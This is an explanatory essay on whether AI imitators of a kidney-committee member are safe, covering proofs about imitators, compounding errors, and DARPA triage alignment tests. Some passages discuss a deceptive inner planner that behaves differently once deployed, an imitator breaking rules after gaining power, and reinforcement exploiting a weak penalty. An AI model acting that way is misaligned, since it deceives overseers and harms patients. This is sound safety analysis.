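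Cohen and colleagues tested the method in a small simulation. An expert at a travel agency chose restaurants for three fussy clients, using four yes-or-no features such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. A client would leave if the recommendations clearly didn't fit their tastes. The machine started with about half a million hypotheses and ran for 32,768 steps, long enough for about 12,300 restaurant requests. Over 20 runs, it consulted the expert an average of about 487 times, or on roughly 4% of requests, and no client left.

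The paper also proves several results that hold far beyond this example. They depend on w, the starting weight of the true hypothesis, and α, a number chosen by the designers that determines how many hypotheses count as leading ones. A smaller α keeps more hypotheses, so the machine is more cautious and asks more often.

- The true hypothesis stays in the leading group for the machine's whole life with probability at least 1 − α/w.
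- Requests for help become rarer over time. If the machine cubes its probability of asking at each step and adds up the results for ever, the expected total is at most N × (24/w + 12) / α³, where N is the number of possible actions.
- If an event would be extremely unlikely with the person deciding every case, there is an upper limit on its probability when the machine decides and the true hypothesis stays in the leading group.

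That limit is zero for an event the person would never cause, but it is very weak for events that are merely unlikely. Suppose there are three possible actions, a starting weight of 0.1 and an α of 0.001, which keeps the true hypothesis in the leading group with at least 99% probability. The limit is then uninformative unless the person's chance of causing the event is below one in 10^3,000. The limit on the number of times the machine asks is about 760 billion, so the theorem would allow it to consult the member about every case the hospital will ever see. The machine in the simulation did much better than that, and Cohen and colleagues say they don't know whether stronger limits are possible.

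The proofs also assume that one of the machine's hypotheses describes exactly how the person decides. A hypothesis can include randomness and depend on everything that has happened so far, so the assumption can in principle hold even for a member who has become more concerned about dependents over the years. But Cohen and colleagues concede that it is often unrealistic, because a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly. They think the machine would plausibly still avoid a bad event if its best approximation of the person rarely caused that event, but they don't prove this. They also have no general advice on estimating w, which the designers need in order to choose α.

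The results about events also require that the person and everyone else react to a decision in the same way whether the person or the machine made it. A committee may not meet this condition. If the other members argued with their colleague but accepted the machine's vote, or always voted against it, the meetings would go differently even if the machine chose exactly as she would have.

The member is about to retire, but this machine would need her to keep answering its calls. It would call mostly when its hypotheses disagreed about what she would do, and those are not always the morally difficult cases. If every leading hypothesis gave her a 50% chance of choosing each of two patients, the lowest probabilities would add up to 1, and the machine would choose at random without asking her. The hospital might well want a person to consider that case.

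### Would a very capable imitator still be safe?

A machine that can only name one of two patients has few ways to do harm. The alignment debate is mostly about much more capable imitators that can write, plan and act over long periods. The machine learning researcher David Krueger gives a reason to worry about them in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). People plan, so a machine that learns to imitate their decisions should learn something like planning, though probably not exactly the planning that people do. It might therefore plan effectively for something people don't want, and could then pursue aims that are useful for almost any purpose, such as gaining resources.

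In Krueger's example, a person plans only a limited number of steps ahead, or wants only a limited amount of something, and the machine learns the person's planning without the limit. The committee member wants her patients to live longer, but she pursues this within the committee's rules and then goes home. A machine that learned her aim without her limits might pressure other hospitals into giving up their kidneys. Krueger says he is very uncertain how much the problem matters. The machine's mistakes could be fairly harmless, and designers could restrict the models they use to make the machine less likely to learn this kind of planning.

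Krueger and Cohen discussed this under *Just Imitate Humans?*. Krueger feared that a machine would learn superhuman planning, which he presumed to be simpler than human planning and therefore easier to learn. Cohen replied that a machine using Bayes' rule would quickly reject the hypothesis that a person is a superhuman planner, because such a planner would have done things that the person didn't do. For example, if one hypothesis gives each of the member's choices a probability of 0.9 and another gives each of them 0.5, then after 100 choices the ratio of the first hypothesis's probability to the second's has grown by a factor of more than 10^25.

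Krueger called this a very good argument, but he was thinking of a neural network, which doesn't apply Bayes' rule exactly. He suggested that networks often learn in sudden leaps, finding a general idea first and the exceptions later. A network might learn that people plan before it learned how they limit their planning, and it would be dangerous in between. More training should teach it the limits, so the danger is greatest if engineers stop training too early or let the machine act while it is still learning. They might not notice that the network hasn't learned the limits if those limits make no difference in their test cases.

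Cohen's reply also covers only hypotheses that make wrong predictions about the record. One hypothesis it doesn't cover is that the member will follow the committee's rules until the hospital first gives her control of the whole region's kidneys, and will then break the rules to help her own patients. This hypothesis predicts all her past decisions as well as the true one does, so her record can't count against it. A machine can reject this hypothesis only because it is more complicated than the hypothesis that she will keep following the rules.

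Cohen and Hutter (2025) make a fuller case in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A machine that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person. An advanced imitator should imitate people well, so they hold any claim that it would cause extinction in this way to a high standard of rigour. They examine six arguments for the claim, including Krueger's, and reject all of them.

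Cohen and Hutter argue, in reply to Krueger, that a good predictor has to account for all its data. A model in which people act like people in most situations but act optimally in a few would be oddly complicated. They also think Krueger's argument relies on two different ideas of competence. People sometimes pursue a goal very thoroughly, as when they spend hours on the wording of a paper, but no one has ever seized all available resources just to be sure of achieving a goal. A capable predictor should be able to distinguish these two kinds of behavior.

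Another worry is that training might produce a network containing a planner with its own goals, which imitates people only so that training will leave it unchanged, and which behaves differently once people put it to use. Cohen and Hutter trace this argument to Hubinger and colleagues, whose examples were about reinforcement learners, and give two reasons to doubt that it applies to imitators. First, the planner would need to believe that its choices affect a world that continues after each round of training, but this belief would not help it predict people. Second, to imitate people, the network must already contain a part that predicts what they would do, so the planner's only job during training would be to approve that part's answers. Cohen and Hutter argue that this job takes no intelligence, so they expect training to gradually remove the planner.

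Cohen and Hutter admit that their second reason isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. Their first reason doesn't depend on that, but it doesn't rule out a planner that holds the belief by accident. In a debate, they can fairly say that no one has shown advanced imitators to be dangerous, but a hospital or regulator that has to approve one may want evidence that it is safe.

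Their opening argument has a weakness too. No human has taken control of humanity, but none has been able to, and plenty of people have wanted more power than they had. Since no one has held that much power, an imitator would have to extrapolate how a person would use it. The other half of the argument is stronger, since hardly anyone wants humanity to die out. But a person with enough power might do many things short of causing extinction, and a faithful copy might do them too.

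An imitator with only human abilities would be in the same position as the rest of us. Cohen's original proposal, however, was to run a great many copies at much faster than human speed, which would give them abilities that no person has. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, from the research organisation LawZero, warns that AIs with human-like drives and superhuman capabilities could be dangerous. A trustworthy committee member's past conduct would be weak evidence of how a copy of her would act if it worked a thousand times faster than she does, in every hospital in the country.

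Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is only about extinction. Even if they are right, a machine doing the committee member's job could still waste kidneys, score poorer patients lower or mislead the board.

### When the machine is only partly an imitator

Today's leading language models learn by more than imitation. Their developers first train them to predict text that people wrote, which is a form of imitation. They then use reinforcement, which rewards answers that score well whether or not a person would have given them. Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues that the models still get almost all their abilities from the first stage. One reader objected that reinforcement makes up a growing share of the training.

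Byrnes partly agrees with Cohen and Hutter. He doesn't expect imitators to be ruthless by default, because the people they imitate are not. But he thinks that imitation alone can't take a machine far beyond what people already know. He expects developers to try to go further by building machines that search for whatever actions bring about a desired result, and he expects those machines to be ruthless unless someone finds a way to prevent it. The hospital doesn't need a machine that goes far beyond the committee member, so his argument doesn't count against giving her seat to a pure imitator, but it is a reason not to assume that a future product will be one.

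Developers can keep some of the benefits of imitation. During reinforcement learning, they can subtract a penalty from the machine's score whenever it strays from the original imitator, called the base. They usually measure the distance as the KL divergence of the new machine from the base, so the penalty is infinite if the new machine has any chance of taking an act that the base would never take. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this protection can fail. The base is a prediction of a person, and a good predictor shouldn't completely rule out acts it knows too little about, so the penalty for those acts is finite.

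The earlier imitator gave a 1% chance to leaving the kidney unused. If the penalty compared a new machine with the committee member herself, the penalty for leaving a kidney unused would be infinite. If it instead compared the new machine with the imitator, the penalty for always leaving the kidney unused would be only log(1 / 0.01), or about 4.6, per decision. If the reward for doing so were larger than that, the machine would learn through reinforcement to waste every kidney.

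The paper's main theorem shows that the problem persists even with an ideal imitator that uses Bayes' rule and favours simple hypotheses. Each hypothesis about the person has a twin that makes the same predictions until some event first happens, and then predicts that the person will do whatever earns nearly the highest reward. The twin's description is slightly longer because it has to include the event, the reward and a search for good actions. If that takes 20 extra bits, the twin starts with about a millionth of the original's weight, and this ratio stays the same until the event because both make identical predictions. After the event, a machine that pursues the reward incurs a total penalty of at most about 20 bits, however long it runs.

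Recording more of the person's behaviour barely helps. Longer records include some simple events that had never happened before, but Cohen and colleagues prove that new ones keep occurring, and that these become more complicated extremely slowly. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous amounts of data. For the hospital, such an event might be a merger or the first kidney grown in a laboratory.

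The theorem is about an ideal predictor that no one could build, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with a real language model, Mixtral 8x7B. The model tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and a machine they trained by reinforcement exploited this. They call the result bad but not catastrophic, and say that current systems were too weak to show the failure in exactly the form they predict. They argue that limiting total variation distance instead would be worse, even if the imitator were perfect. With a limit of 1%, a machine could take a disastrous action 1% of the time even if the person never would.

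Cohen and colleagues propose using the imitator that asks for help as the base. That imitator gives zero probability to any act that one of its leading hypotheses rules out, so the penalty for such an act becomes infinite again. They describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The remedy works in theory, but the ideal version needs far too much computation, and they had no practical version to test.

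How much of this matters to the hospital depends on what the firm is selling. A small neural network fitted to the member's record is a pure imitator, but it is safe mostly because it can only name a patient. It couldn't waste a kidney or email the board even if it had learned nothing from her. A commercial language model with access to files and email could do both, and the copycat argument covers it only in part because its training included reinforcement learning. The hospital could withhold that access and accept only a patient's name from the model. It would still have to check whether the model was choosing by race, because the member might have named either patient in any given case.

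## What does the machine do in situations the person never faced?

The most serious decisions in a role are often the rarest, so a person's record may contain few or none of them. Suppose that about once in twenty years, a failure at the region's dialysis centre leaves forty patients in urgent need of a kidney. If the committee member's record covers ten years, there is about a 61% chance that it includes no such emergency. Even if it includes one, that emergency counts as only one of several hundred training examples, so the machine can get it wrong and still have a low average error.

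Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a machine's training examples and those it encounters in use. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut cites neural networks that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays and then did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. He also imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on a counter that held only mugs and ingredients. If someone leaves a vase there, nothing in the robot's training indicates whether breaking it would be good, bad or neutral. Engineers could add vases to the training, but they can't list every object in advance, and people keep making new ones.

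The member's record leaves a similar gap. In the dialysis emergency, she might go on comparing patients one at a time, or she might decide that the committee should save as many people as it can. Her past choices could fit both policies, just as they fit both age and years gained. The hospital could ask her now what she would do, but only about emergencies that someone has thought of.

### How one mistake leads to another

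A machine can also end up in unfamiliar situations through its own mistakes. Suppose the member always notices when a patient's health is failing and gets them a kidney before they become too ill for surgery. Her record contains hardly any patients close to that point. In March, a machine trained on it wrongly passes over a failing patient. By April, he is sicker than almost anyone in the record, so the machine has few similar cases to draw on and is more likely to misjudge him again. By June, several such patients are waiting at once, which she never let happen and so never had to resolve. A test on separate pairs of patients would miss this problem, because the machine's choice in one pair doesn't affect the next.

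Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how fast these errors can accumulate. Suppose a machine chooses wrongly in a fraction ε of the situations that the person's own decisions lead to. If it then acts alone for T steps, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average. With a 1% error rate and 50 steps, that is 25 mistakes, compared with 0.5 if mistakes had no effect on later steps.

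The 25-mistake figure is a worst case. An average error rate of 1% over 50 steps could mean a 50% chance of a mistake at the first step and no risk afterwards, as long as the machine stays in familiar situations. If a mistake at the first step leads to unfamiliar situations where the machine gets every step wrong, it will make 50 mistakes half the time, or 25 on average. If the risk is instead 1% at every step, and the machine gets everything wrong after its first mistake, the average is about 11. Over 100 steps, that average rises to about 37.

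Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It has four steps:

1. The machine learns from the person's recorded decisions.
2. The machine acts, and the engineers record the situations it gets into. The person can make some of the decisions in early rounds, when the machine is still poor.
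3. The person says what she would have done in each of those situations.
4. The engineers add her answers to all the earlier examples, train the machine again and return to the second step.

After several rounds, the engineers keep the version that does best in new tests. Ross and colleagues used the method to teach machines to steer in a racing game and to play Super Mario Bros., where it did better than earlier approaches.

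With this training, the bound becomes uTε, where ε is the error rate in the situations the machine itself gets into, and u is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the person takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, the bound for 50 steps and a 1% error rate falls from 25 to 0.5. The improvement is smaller when mistakes are harder to repair. A committee can often make up for passing over a patient by giving him the next kidney, but not if he has died. If one wrong step could ruin everything that follows, u could be as high as 50, and the bound would be 25 again.

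The hospital couldn't let an untrained machine give away real kidneys to see what went wrong, so the engineers would have to simulate the waiting list. The member would then have to say what she would do with lists she would never have allowed to develop. She would be guessing about unfamiliar cases, and she might be less consistent than in her ordinary work.

DAgger also counts every disagreement with the person equally. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2014) gives the example of learning to drive beside a cliff. A machine that drove straight off the edge could score well, because the expert would keep going straight from then on, which is easy to imitate. The paper proposes taking into account how bad each mistake would be, since even a rough estimate can help. At the hospital, the engineers would need someone to make a moral judgement about how much worse it is to waste a kidney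 than to choose the other patient in a close case.

### When the errors grow more slowly

The quadratic growth is not inevitable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that a machine can avoid it using recorded examples alone if four conditions hold:

- The engineers' set of possible models includes one that decides exactly as the person does.
- Training maximises the probability that the model gives to the person's recorded choices, instead of counting mismatches.
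- The same model makes the decision at every step.
- The person always makes the same choice in the same situation.

The proof looks at whole sequences of decisions. Until the machine first departs from the person's choices, the two face the same situations. The chance that it ever departs is therefore the same whether the engineers follow the person's run or the machine's own, and the record can be used to estimate it. If each step can cost at most 1, the total loss compared with the person is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

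8T × log(2N/δ) / n

where N is the number of possible models and n is the number of complete sequences in the record. For 50 steps, a million possible models and a δ of 5%, this comes to about 7,000 / n. To guarantee a total loss of no more than one completely wrong step, the engineers would need about 7,000 sequences of 50 decisions each. For 100 steps they would need twice as many sequences, not four times as many. Real machines often need far fewer examples than such guarantees require, but no committee member will ever make 350,000 decisions.

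Foster and colleagues show that, under the same conditions, no method that corrects the machine as it acts can do better in general. They also trained machines to control a walking figure and play an Atari game, and the machines did not do noticeably worse relative to the expert on longer tasks. Each machine was a neural network of the same design as the expert, so these experiments met the first condition.

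The committee member doesn't meet the fourth condition, because a person often answers the same hard question differently at different times. Foster and colleagues show that with an inconsistent expert, the number of sequences needed can again grow with the square of the number of steps, unless no single choice makes much difference to the final result. She may not meet the first condition either, since some people in the kidney interviews chose in ways that common models can't represent.

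More recent research suggests that the first condition matters most. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that when no available model matches the expert exactly, ordinary training can produce a machine that is much further from the expert than the best available model is, by a factor that grows with the number of steps. Any method that adds up a separate error for each step has this problem, including methods that correct the machine as it acts. A method that compares whole sequences avoids it in theory, but requires too much computation to be practical. Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) also suggest that growing errors have more to do with a model's inability to represent the expert than with a shortage of examples.

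A poor match between the model and the person it learns from can cause errors even in a single decision. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, where they trained small language models on worked solutions to arithmetic and mathematics problems. When the solutions came from a version of the same model that had improved through reinforcement learning, the student matched its teacher, and live correction added nothing. When they came from a source the student couldn't represent, such as a much more capable model, the student performed well below its teacher. In a number puzzle, a student trained on this second kind of source also did much worse on unfamiliar problems. This is a reason for the hospital to choose a model flexible enough to represent the member's way of deciding, in addition to collecting more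 of her decisions.

Live correction is still useful when the match is imperfect. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) used a version of DAgger to train two small language models to fix software. A larger model took some of the turns and showed what it would have done at every turn. The students solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the problems in a standard test, 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than with the next best training method. But their teacher was a machine that could answer at every turn of every run. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), the expert instead takes over partway through the student's run and finishes it. A committee member might find this easier, since she could take over the simulated waiting list in June and show how she would rescue it.

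How quickly errors grow also depends on the kind of action. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps when the machine chooses from a continuous range, such as how far to turn a wheel, but no faster than a power of the number of steps when it chooses from a fixed set of options. A machine that picks one of two patients therefore avoids exponential growth, but one that copies a surgeon's hand movements may not.

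### The person may judge badly too

In all of these results, the person's choice counts as the right answer, even in situations she has never faced. The researcher Wei Dai argues that people have what he calls human safety problems. Machine learning systems often work well on inputs like their training data and badly on others, and he sees no reason to expect human values to be different. A person's moral judgement develops in a limited range of circumstances. It may fail when technology creates new kinds of choices, when the person suddenly gains a great deal of power, or when a skilled manipulator finds a persuasive but wrong argument. A perfect copy of the person would fail in the same ways.

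Wei Dai imagines someone playing a game on a very powerful computer who discovers that the game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem conscious. The player must decide whether he may shut the game down, and whether it matters if he saves it first, never plans to resume it, or knows that identical creatures exist in other copies. Leaving the game on could also be a mistake, because it might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere. Few people would trust their first reaction to all these questions.

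Almost everyone agrees that people can behave badly in strange situations, but they disagree about how strange the situations have to be. On the milder view, human judgement fails in rare cases, much as software with bugs does. Wei Dai suspects that people behave sensibly only in a small range of possible situations and badly outside it. If he is right, the member's ten good years on a committee are little evidence of how she would act with sole control of a whole region's kidneys, and a copy of her given that control would be no safer.

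One reply is that people have safeguards. Wei Dai counts moral and philosophical reflection among them, since people can reconsider a choice that seemed right at first. A critic thinks that reflection is more dangerous than instinct, because it can lead almost anywhere, and that instinct keeps it in check. For example, someone might reason that killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age, and reject the idea only because killing so many people feels wrong. Wei Dai answers that gut feelings come from a narrow range of experience and can't be trusted outside it, as the game shows.

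Wei Dai came to think that instinct and reflection should check each other. When they disagree, the person feels confused and has a reason to slow down. But people are good at finding reasons for what they already want, so instinct and reflection can make the same mistake, and one can be so strong that it overrides the other. Explicit reasoning has still served people well in environments very unlike those in which humans evolved, but it may need plenty of time and honest discussion, which someone facing an emergency or a skilled manipulator may not have.

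A copy might not have these safeguards. If the member felt uneasy about a case, slept on it and then chose the younger patient, her record would show only the choice. A small neural network trained on such records would have no separate instinct and reflection to compare, and it would answer a strange case as quickly as an ordinary one. The hospital could record her hesitations and requests for more time, and train the machine to flag similar cases, but this would work best for cases like those where she had already hesitated.

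Another proposal is that the machine should aim for what the person would decide in a safe and familiar setting, with enough time, support and protection from manipulation. It would still learn from her actual decisions but would treat those she made under pressure as less reliable. One objection is that someone in the middle of an emergency may understand it better than someone thinking about it from a distance. Supporters reply that the idealised person could choose to have whatever experiences she thought she needed. That makes the ideal more attractive, but no one could observe what the idealised person would decide, so the engineers would have to judge which of her actual decisions came close to it.

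### The same seat, a different position

The member decides one case at a time and often learns how one patient did before she decides about the next. If 200 hospitals used a machine that chose exactly as she would, it could misjudge a new kind of patient in all of them in the same week, before anyone had seen the results. If 200 different people made the decisions, some would probably choose differently, and the contrast might expose the mistake.

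People who want a particular decision can also test their requests on a copy of the machine. A clinic that had a copy could try thousands of descriptions of the same patient. If only one description in a thousand changed the decision, a clinic that tried 5,000 would have a better than 99% chance of finding one that worked. The member herself would become suspicious long before the fiftieth version of the file, and she would remember which clinic sent it.

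The machine never gets tired, which is an advantage in a long meeting, but tiredness also gives a person reason to stop, ask a colleague or leave a hard case until the morning. The machine also faces no consequences for its decisions, whereas the member could face an inquiry or lose her job, and she may meet the family of a patient she turned down. Those pressures influenced her recorded choices, so the machine will reproduce some of their effects in similar cases. In a new kind of case, she would feel them again and might hold back, while the machine could rely only on her old choices. The absence of these pressures could sometimes be an advantage, since fear of blame can lead people to refuse a risky operation that would be best for the patient.

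The member can also change her mind after the machine's training data ends. Suppose that two years after she retires, a new drug makes kidneys last as long in former heavy drinkers as in anyone else. If she had marked these patients down only because of their prognosis, she would stop when she read about the drug. The machine would keep marking them down, and because she has retired, there would be no new decisions to train it on. The engineers could correct this by hand if they knew why she had marked those patients down.

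### Referring unfamiliar cases to the person

Plaut argues that designers should accept that machines will face situations unlike those they were trained on, and should train them to notice this and ask for help. He doesn't think people can supervise every action, because they respond too slowly and there will be too many machines. If each machine asked only when it needed to, one person might be able to oversee many machines. While it waited for an answer, a machine could do nothing or follow a safe routine. The online imitator designed by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also asks for help when its leading hypotheses about the person conflict.

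For this to work, the machine has to detect that a case is unfamiliar. Plaut and his collaborators tested this in a video game called CoinRun, where a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the machine collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the machine still ran to the right-hand wall. They then let the machine hand control to a mentor who knew the goal and played the rest of the level.

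Several established methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help at random. Two simple rules did best, though Plaut says all the methods had moderate success at most. Under one rule, the machine asked for help when its preferred action had a low probability. Under the other, it had a fixed chance of asking at every step, so it asked more often on levels that took a long time. Plaut notes that this second rule worked only because running to the wall did no harm. It wouldn't help a committee, because the machine would have given the kidney away at the first step.

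The first rule has a different weakness, because a machine can be very confident about a case unlike any in its training record. Suppose a 60-year-old woman who fosters 12 children needs a kidney, and so does a 30-year-old man with two children. On the earlier scale (a point per dependent, minus one per 20 years of age), she scores 9 and he scores 0.5, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 99.98% chance that the member would choose her. But if no patient in the record had more than five dependents, the record contains no evidence that the twelfth child should count as much as the first. Because the first rule refers only low-confidence cases to the member, it would leave this one to the machine while referring many close but ordinary ones.

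Engineers could catch this case by checking whether each number falls within the range in the record, but they could not catch one that is unusual for a reason the file doesn't include. For instance, if the donor's family had agreed to donate only because someone lied to them, the patients' details could look normal.

Suppose a better detector caught 90% of unfamiliar cases and wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary ones. If 10 of the hospital's 1,000 cases a year were unfamiliar, it would refer about 59 cases to the member, 9 of them unfamiliar, and miss one. That is manageable for one hospital, but across 200 hospitals the total would be about 11,700 cases a year, or some 47 every working day, most of them false alarms. Plaut accepts that asking for help becomes unworkable when there are too many machines for each supervisor. He argues that people shouldn't deploy machines they can't partly supervise,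 at least where the stakes are high.

Some decisions also leave no time to ask. A battlefield medic may have only a minute or two to choose between casualties, and while a machine waits for an answer, one or both of them go untreated. Kidney committees have longer, but a donated kidney stays usable for only a limited time. Designers therefore have to choose a default in advance, and in triage every default puts someone at risk.

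Referral can also send the person the hardest cases, where her own judgement is least reliable. Unlike the machine, she could at least telephone the ward, talk to colleagues or admit that she didn't know. These safeguards work better if she has time to use them and no one is trying to manipulate her.

Some time after she retires, the member will be unable or unwilling to take calls, but new kinds of cases will still come up. The hospital could refer those cases to the rest of the committee, who may disagree with her. If it did, the machine would stand in for her only in cases similar to those she had already decided.

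## How can the machine be tested when there is no agreed right answer?

Even if the committee kept the unfamiliar cases for itself, the hospital would want to test the machine before trusting it with the familiar ones. The usual test compares a machine's answers with the right ones, but nobody has a list of right answers about who should get a kidney, so the hospital needs another standard.

In 2022, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced a programme to find a way to test such machines. The programme, In the Moment, began with battlefield triage, where a medic with several casualties and few supplies must choose whom to treat first. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) describes a difficult decision as one that has no right answer and on which even trusted experts disagree.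 The person making it is also short of time, unsure of the facts and torn between values. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate such decisions to an algorithm. The programme therefore tests whether experts would delegate their decisions to the machine, a question they can answer even when they disagree about the decisions themselves.

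### From a medic's priorities to a score

The programme's method has four steps:

1. Researchers measure the decision-maker attributes of a trusted medic.
2. Engineers tune an algorithm to those attributes.
3. Researchers calculate an alignment score, which measures how closely the algorithm's decisions match the medic's attributes.
4. Triage professionals read records of decisions without knowing who or what made them, and say which decision-maker they would delegate to.

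In DARPA's original plan, some of the records in the last step came from the tuned algorithm, some from a baseline algorithm that had no information about the medic's attributes, and some from a human professional.

For the first step, suppose a medic answers a series of questions about two casualties, one of whom caused the accident that injured them both. In the first question, the person who caused the accident has slightly worse injuries than the other, and the gap widens with each question. The wider the gap has to be before the medic treats that person first, the more the medic cares about blame, so the gap at which the medic switches can serve as a score for that attribute.

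This differs from copying the medic's past decisions. Matt Turek, the programme manager, says in DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) that difficult triage decisions will probably need methods that don't rely mainly on training data, because methods that do can be brittle. A medic's record may include no mass-casualty event, but her attributes could still guide a machine through one if she would keep the same priorities. There is some evidence that people do. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues) reports that medics' scores on an attribute assessment predicted their behaviour in a virtual-reality emergency, including the order in which they treated casualties. Because the emergency was simulated, this result can't show whether they would keep those priorities under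 fire.

For the second step, the software company Kitware built several of the programme's algorithms. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a version in which a language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute. A simple calculation, not the language model, then picks the option closest to the medic's profile.

Suppose a soldier ignores a safety order and sets off a grenade, injuring himself and a passing driver from another unit. Their injuries are equally serious, and the medic belongs to the soldier's unit. Two of the attributes that McVay and colleagues measured matter here. Merit focus is the tendency to rank patients by their moral responsibility for what happened, and affiliation focus is the tendency to favour patients from one's own unit. The table gives invented ratings for the two options and invented profiles for two medics, all on a scale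 from 0 to 1.

| | Merit focus | Affiliation focus |
|---|---|---|
| Option: treat the soldier first | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Option: treat the driver first | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| First medic's profile | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Second medic's profile | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Treating the driver first differs from the first medic's profile by 0.2 on merit and 0.1 on affiliation, a total of 0.3. Treating the soldier first differs by 1.3, so a machine tuned to the first medic treats the driver first. For the second medic the totals are reversed, so a machine tuned to her treats the soldier first.

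Kitware (2025) calculated the alignment score as 1 minus the gap between the average attribute value of the machine's choices and the target. Tuning improved this score by an average of 31% over an untuned baseline.

Because the alignment score compares averages, it can hide complete disagreement. Suppose a medic faces ten pairs of patients, and in each pair one patient is to blame for the accident. In five pairs the injuries are about equal, and she treats the blameless patient. In the other five the patient to blame is bleeding to death, and she treats him. If choosing the blameless patient counts as 1 and choosing the other as 0, her average is 0.5. A machine that made the opposite choice every time would let five people bleed to death while it treated minor wounds. Its average would also be 0.5, so its alignment score would be a perfect 1 even though its fidelity was zero. The hospital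 could avoid this by scoring each decision separately, or by grouping similar cases and comparing the averages within each group.

### Matching a group or matching one person

DARPA's In the Moment program borrowed its standard from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about exactly where an organ's edge lies on a scan, so researchers compare an algorithm's line with the lines many radiologists have drawn. If the algorithm's line lies within the experts' spread over many trials, they count its performance as comparable to a human's. The program aimed to compare an algorithm's decisions with those of trusted medics in the same way.

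Falling within a group's spread is much easier than matching one of its members. Suppose five trusted medics score 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 on merit focus. A machine set to 0.5 is in the middle of the group, but only one medic decides that way. A machine set to 0.9 is also within the spread, but its choices might appal the medic who scored 0.1. Even if each of a machine's choices is one that at least one medic would have made, the choices could form a pattern that none of the five would accept, such as excusing reckless behaviour by officers but punishing it in privates.

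Drexel University's *Drexel Joins DARPA Effort to Develop AI Algorithm to Mimic Human Decision* describes one team's plan to align its system first with a group of trusted decision-makers and then, in a more complex stage, with one specific person, and to test for both kinds of alignment. The system relied on case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by adapting the solutions to similar past cases.

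For the machine replacing the committee member, only the second kind of match is evidence that it is faithful to her. The first is still useful as a check on her. If her machine gave far more weight to missed appointments than any of the other trusted committee members did, the hospital would have reason to ask why, though it would still have to decide whether she or the others were mistaken.

### How well can engineers tune a machine?

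The programme's researchers needed scenarios in which different attributes lead to different choices. Hu and colleagues published a set of 62 in 2024, covering the six attributes introduced earlier. Utilitarianism has 21 scenarios, moral desert and continuing care 12 each, risk aversion 8, fairness 6 and protocol focus 3. Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios and labelled each choice as high or low on an attribute, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels. A machine gets a scenario right if it picks a choice with the label it was told to aim for. Accuracy therefore measures how well the machine follows a description. It does not measure whether the choice was good or whether any medic would have made it.

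Hu and colleagues also found a way to make the models follow the description more closely. They ran each model five times with instructions describing the target and five times with instructions describing its opposite, then subtracted the second set of votes from the first. For example, if the target is high fairness, a model might pick patient A three times and patient B twice with the high-fairness instructions. With the low-fairness instructions, it might pick A all five times. A then scores 3 − 5 = −2 and B scores 2 − 0 = 2, so the method selects B, even though the model picked A in eight of the ten runs. The method finds the option that the instructions push the model towards, which may not be the one it usually picks.

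With this method, the best model, Llama 2 13B, made the right choice 83.0% of the time when aiming for a high level of an attribute and 86.4% when aiming for a low one. Without tuning, it scored about 50% on both. Falcon 7B scored below 50% on both even with the method. These were small models from 2023, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested newer models on the same scenarios in 2025. The untuned models scored exactly 50% on nearly every attribute. Any machine that ignores the target scores 50%, because each scenario counts once with a high target and once with a low one. When the researchers described the target in the prompt, four language models averaged between 65.7% and 75.3%. The larger version of Kaleido, a model that estimates which values are relevant to each option and whether they support it, had the best average, 82.6%. It scored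 100% on protocol focus, but that attribute had only three scenarios, so the score represents six correct answers. It scored 50% on fairness, no better than a machine that ignores the target.

In *DecisionFlow*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported frequent alignment errors in the original scenarios. They revised the scenarios, expanded the set to 200 cases and had people check the results. They also tried a more structured method, in which the language model lists the possible actions and the relevant facts, weights each fact according to the target, drops facts whose weight is too low, and adds up the rest. If the target is high fairness, for instance, the model should drop the patients' social status and keep the severity of their injuries. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model's choice matched its target.

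| Model and method | High targets | Low targets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct answer | 85.5 | 14.5 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4, structured method | 77.7 | 55.3 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 88.0 | 22.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4o, majority of three answers | 89.0 | 49.5 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4o, structured method | 90.5 | 68.0 | 79.3 |

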